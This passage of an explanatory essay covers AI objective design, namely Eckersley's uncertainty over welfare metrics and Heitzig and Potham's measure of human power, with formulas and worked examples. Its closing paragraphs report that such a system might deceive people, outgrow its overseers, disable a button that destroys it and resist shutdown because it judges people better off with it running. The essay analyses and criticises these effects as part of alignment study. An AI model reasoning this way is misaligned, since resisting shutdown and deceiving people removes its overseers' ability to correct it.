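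Harsanyi's argument for a single scale assumed that society can compare any two options. Eckersley drops that assumption. His system would act when one option was clearly more likely than the others to be best, and otherwise do something else, such as ask a person. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful AI systems with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disable other agents, and that systems with uncertain objectives will do so only when those agents threaten a wide range of objectives.

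The theorem is a weak objection to most welfare metrics, because systems such as tutors and diet apps have little effect on who exists. It matters more for systems that allocate medical care or advise on population policy. Eckersley expects similar conflicts among wellbeing, freedom, knowledge and fairness, and researchers have already proved some impossibility results about fairness.

Uncertainty also helps only if a system acts on it. If a system is 70% confident in one welfare metric and 30% in another, and it maximizes the expected value, it maximizes 0.7 times the first plus 0.3 times the second, which is again a single metric with fixed weights. Asking a person avoids this, but if all AI systems shared the same doubts, they would send people the same hard cases, and a tired supervisor might start approving whatever the system listed first.

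### Measuring what people are able to do

The last design keeps a common target but measures people's power instead of their welfare. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that AI systems increase people's power to pursue whatever goals they might have. This would not require knowing what anyone actually wants. They rebuilt the measure from a longer list of axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026).

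For each goal g that a person might have, let C(g) be the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried, with a discount for delay. With the setting that Heitzig and Potham consider most natural, the person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

The sum covers all possible goals, and the unit is the bit. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and someone with four has 2 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes a person can reliably bring about, so someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

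To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives most weight to those with the least power. In its simplest form it is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I)

where the sum now covers everyone. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them loses their only choice, that person's term rises to 1, and the sum stays above 1 however powerful the other becomes. No gain to the second person can make up for the first person's loss.

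This helps protect each person's last choice, but gains to a larger group can still outweigh that protection. With three people at 1 bit each, the sum starts at 1.5. Taking away one person's last choice would raise total power on this measure if each of the other two went from two options to more than four. Heitzig and Potham include a parameter, ξ, that strengthens the protection. To protect one person against any gains to k others, ξ must be at least log₂(k + 1), which is about 20 for a million others.

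They derive several appealing behaviors from the measure. A system would not overwhelm people with options, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. It would make binding commitments so that people could predict what it will do. It would ask for confirmation before an irreversible action. If there were a 10% chance that a person gives a mistaken order, and a mild preference for speed, it would ask once and then obey.

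There is little experimental evidence so far. Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot in a tiny grid world where a locked door kept a person from some of the squares. The robot did not know which square the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

Measuring power also avoids one of the worst problems with life satisfaction, because a system would gain nothing by lowering a lonely man's expectations.

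Other problems remain in a different form. The measure treats every goal alike, so the result depends on which goals the designers list and how finely they divide them. Suppose someone can choose among four careers, which is 2 bits, and independently among 64 flavors of ice cream, which is 6 bits. If all but one of the careers disappeared, increasing the number of flavors to 256 would keep the total at 8 bits. The system also relies on a model of how people behave, and Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to "wishful thinking" about how much power people have.

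They also list side effects. A system might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them coordinate. It might become more powerful than the people it does research for, because only it would understand some of the results. It would usually allow people to pause it, unless it thought they depended on it too much. In most versions of their model, it would disable a button that destroys it, since losing its help would permanently reduce people's power.

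Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase human power as measured. That is a weak defense if the measure might be wrong, and they accept that it almost certainly misses some important aspects of power. They would therefore have systems maximize the measure only softly, by choosing better-scoring actions more often but not always the best one. They also mention using it as a constraint on some other goal, for example by requiring that human power never fall, but note that there may be no action that satisfies this requirement.

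Using the measure as a shared target would therefore replace disagreement about what makes a life good with disagreement about which options count. That may be an improvement, since people with very different values can all benefit from being able to pursue them. But if people decided the measure was mistaken and wanted to shut down the systems that used it, those systems would have calculated, using the same measure, that people were better off with them running.
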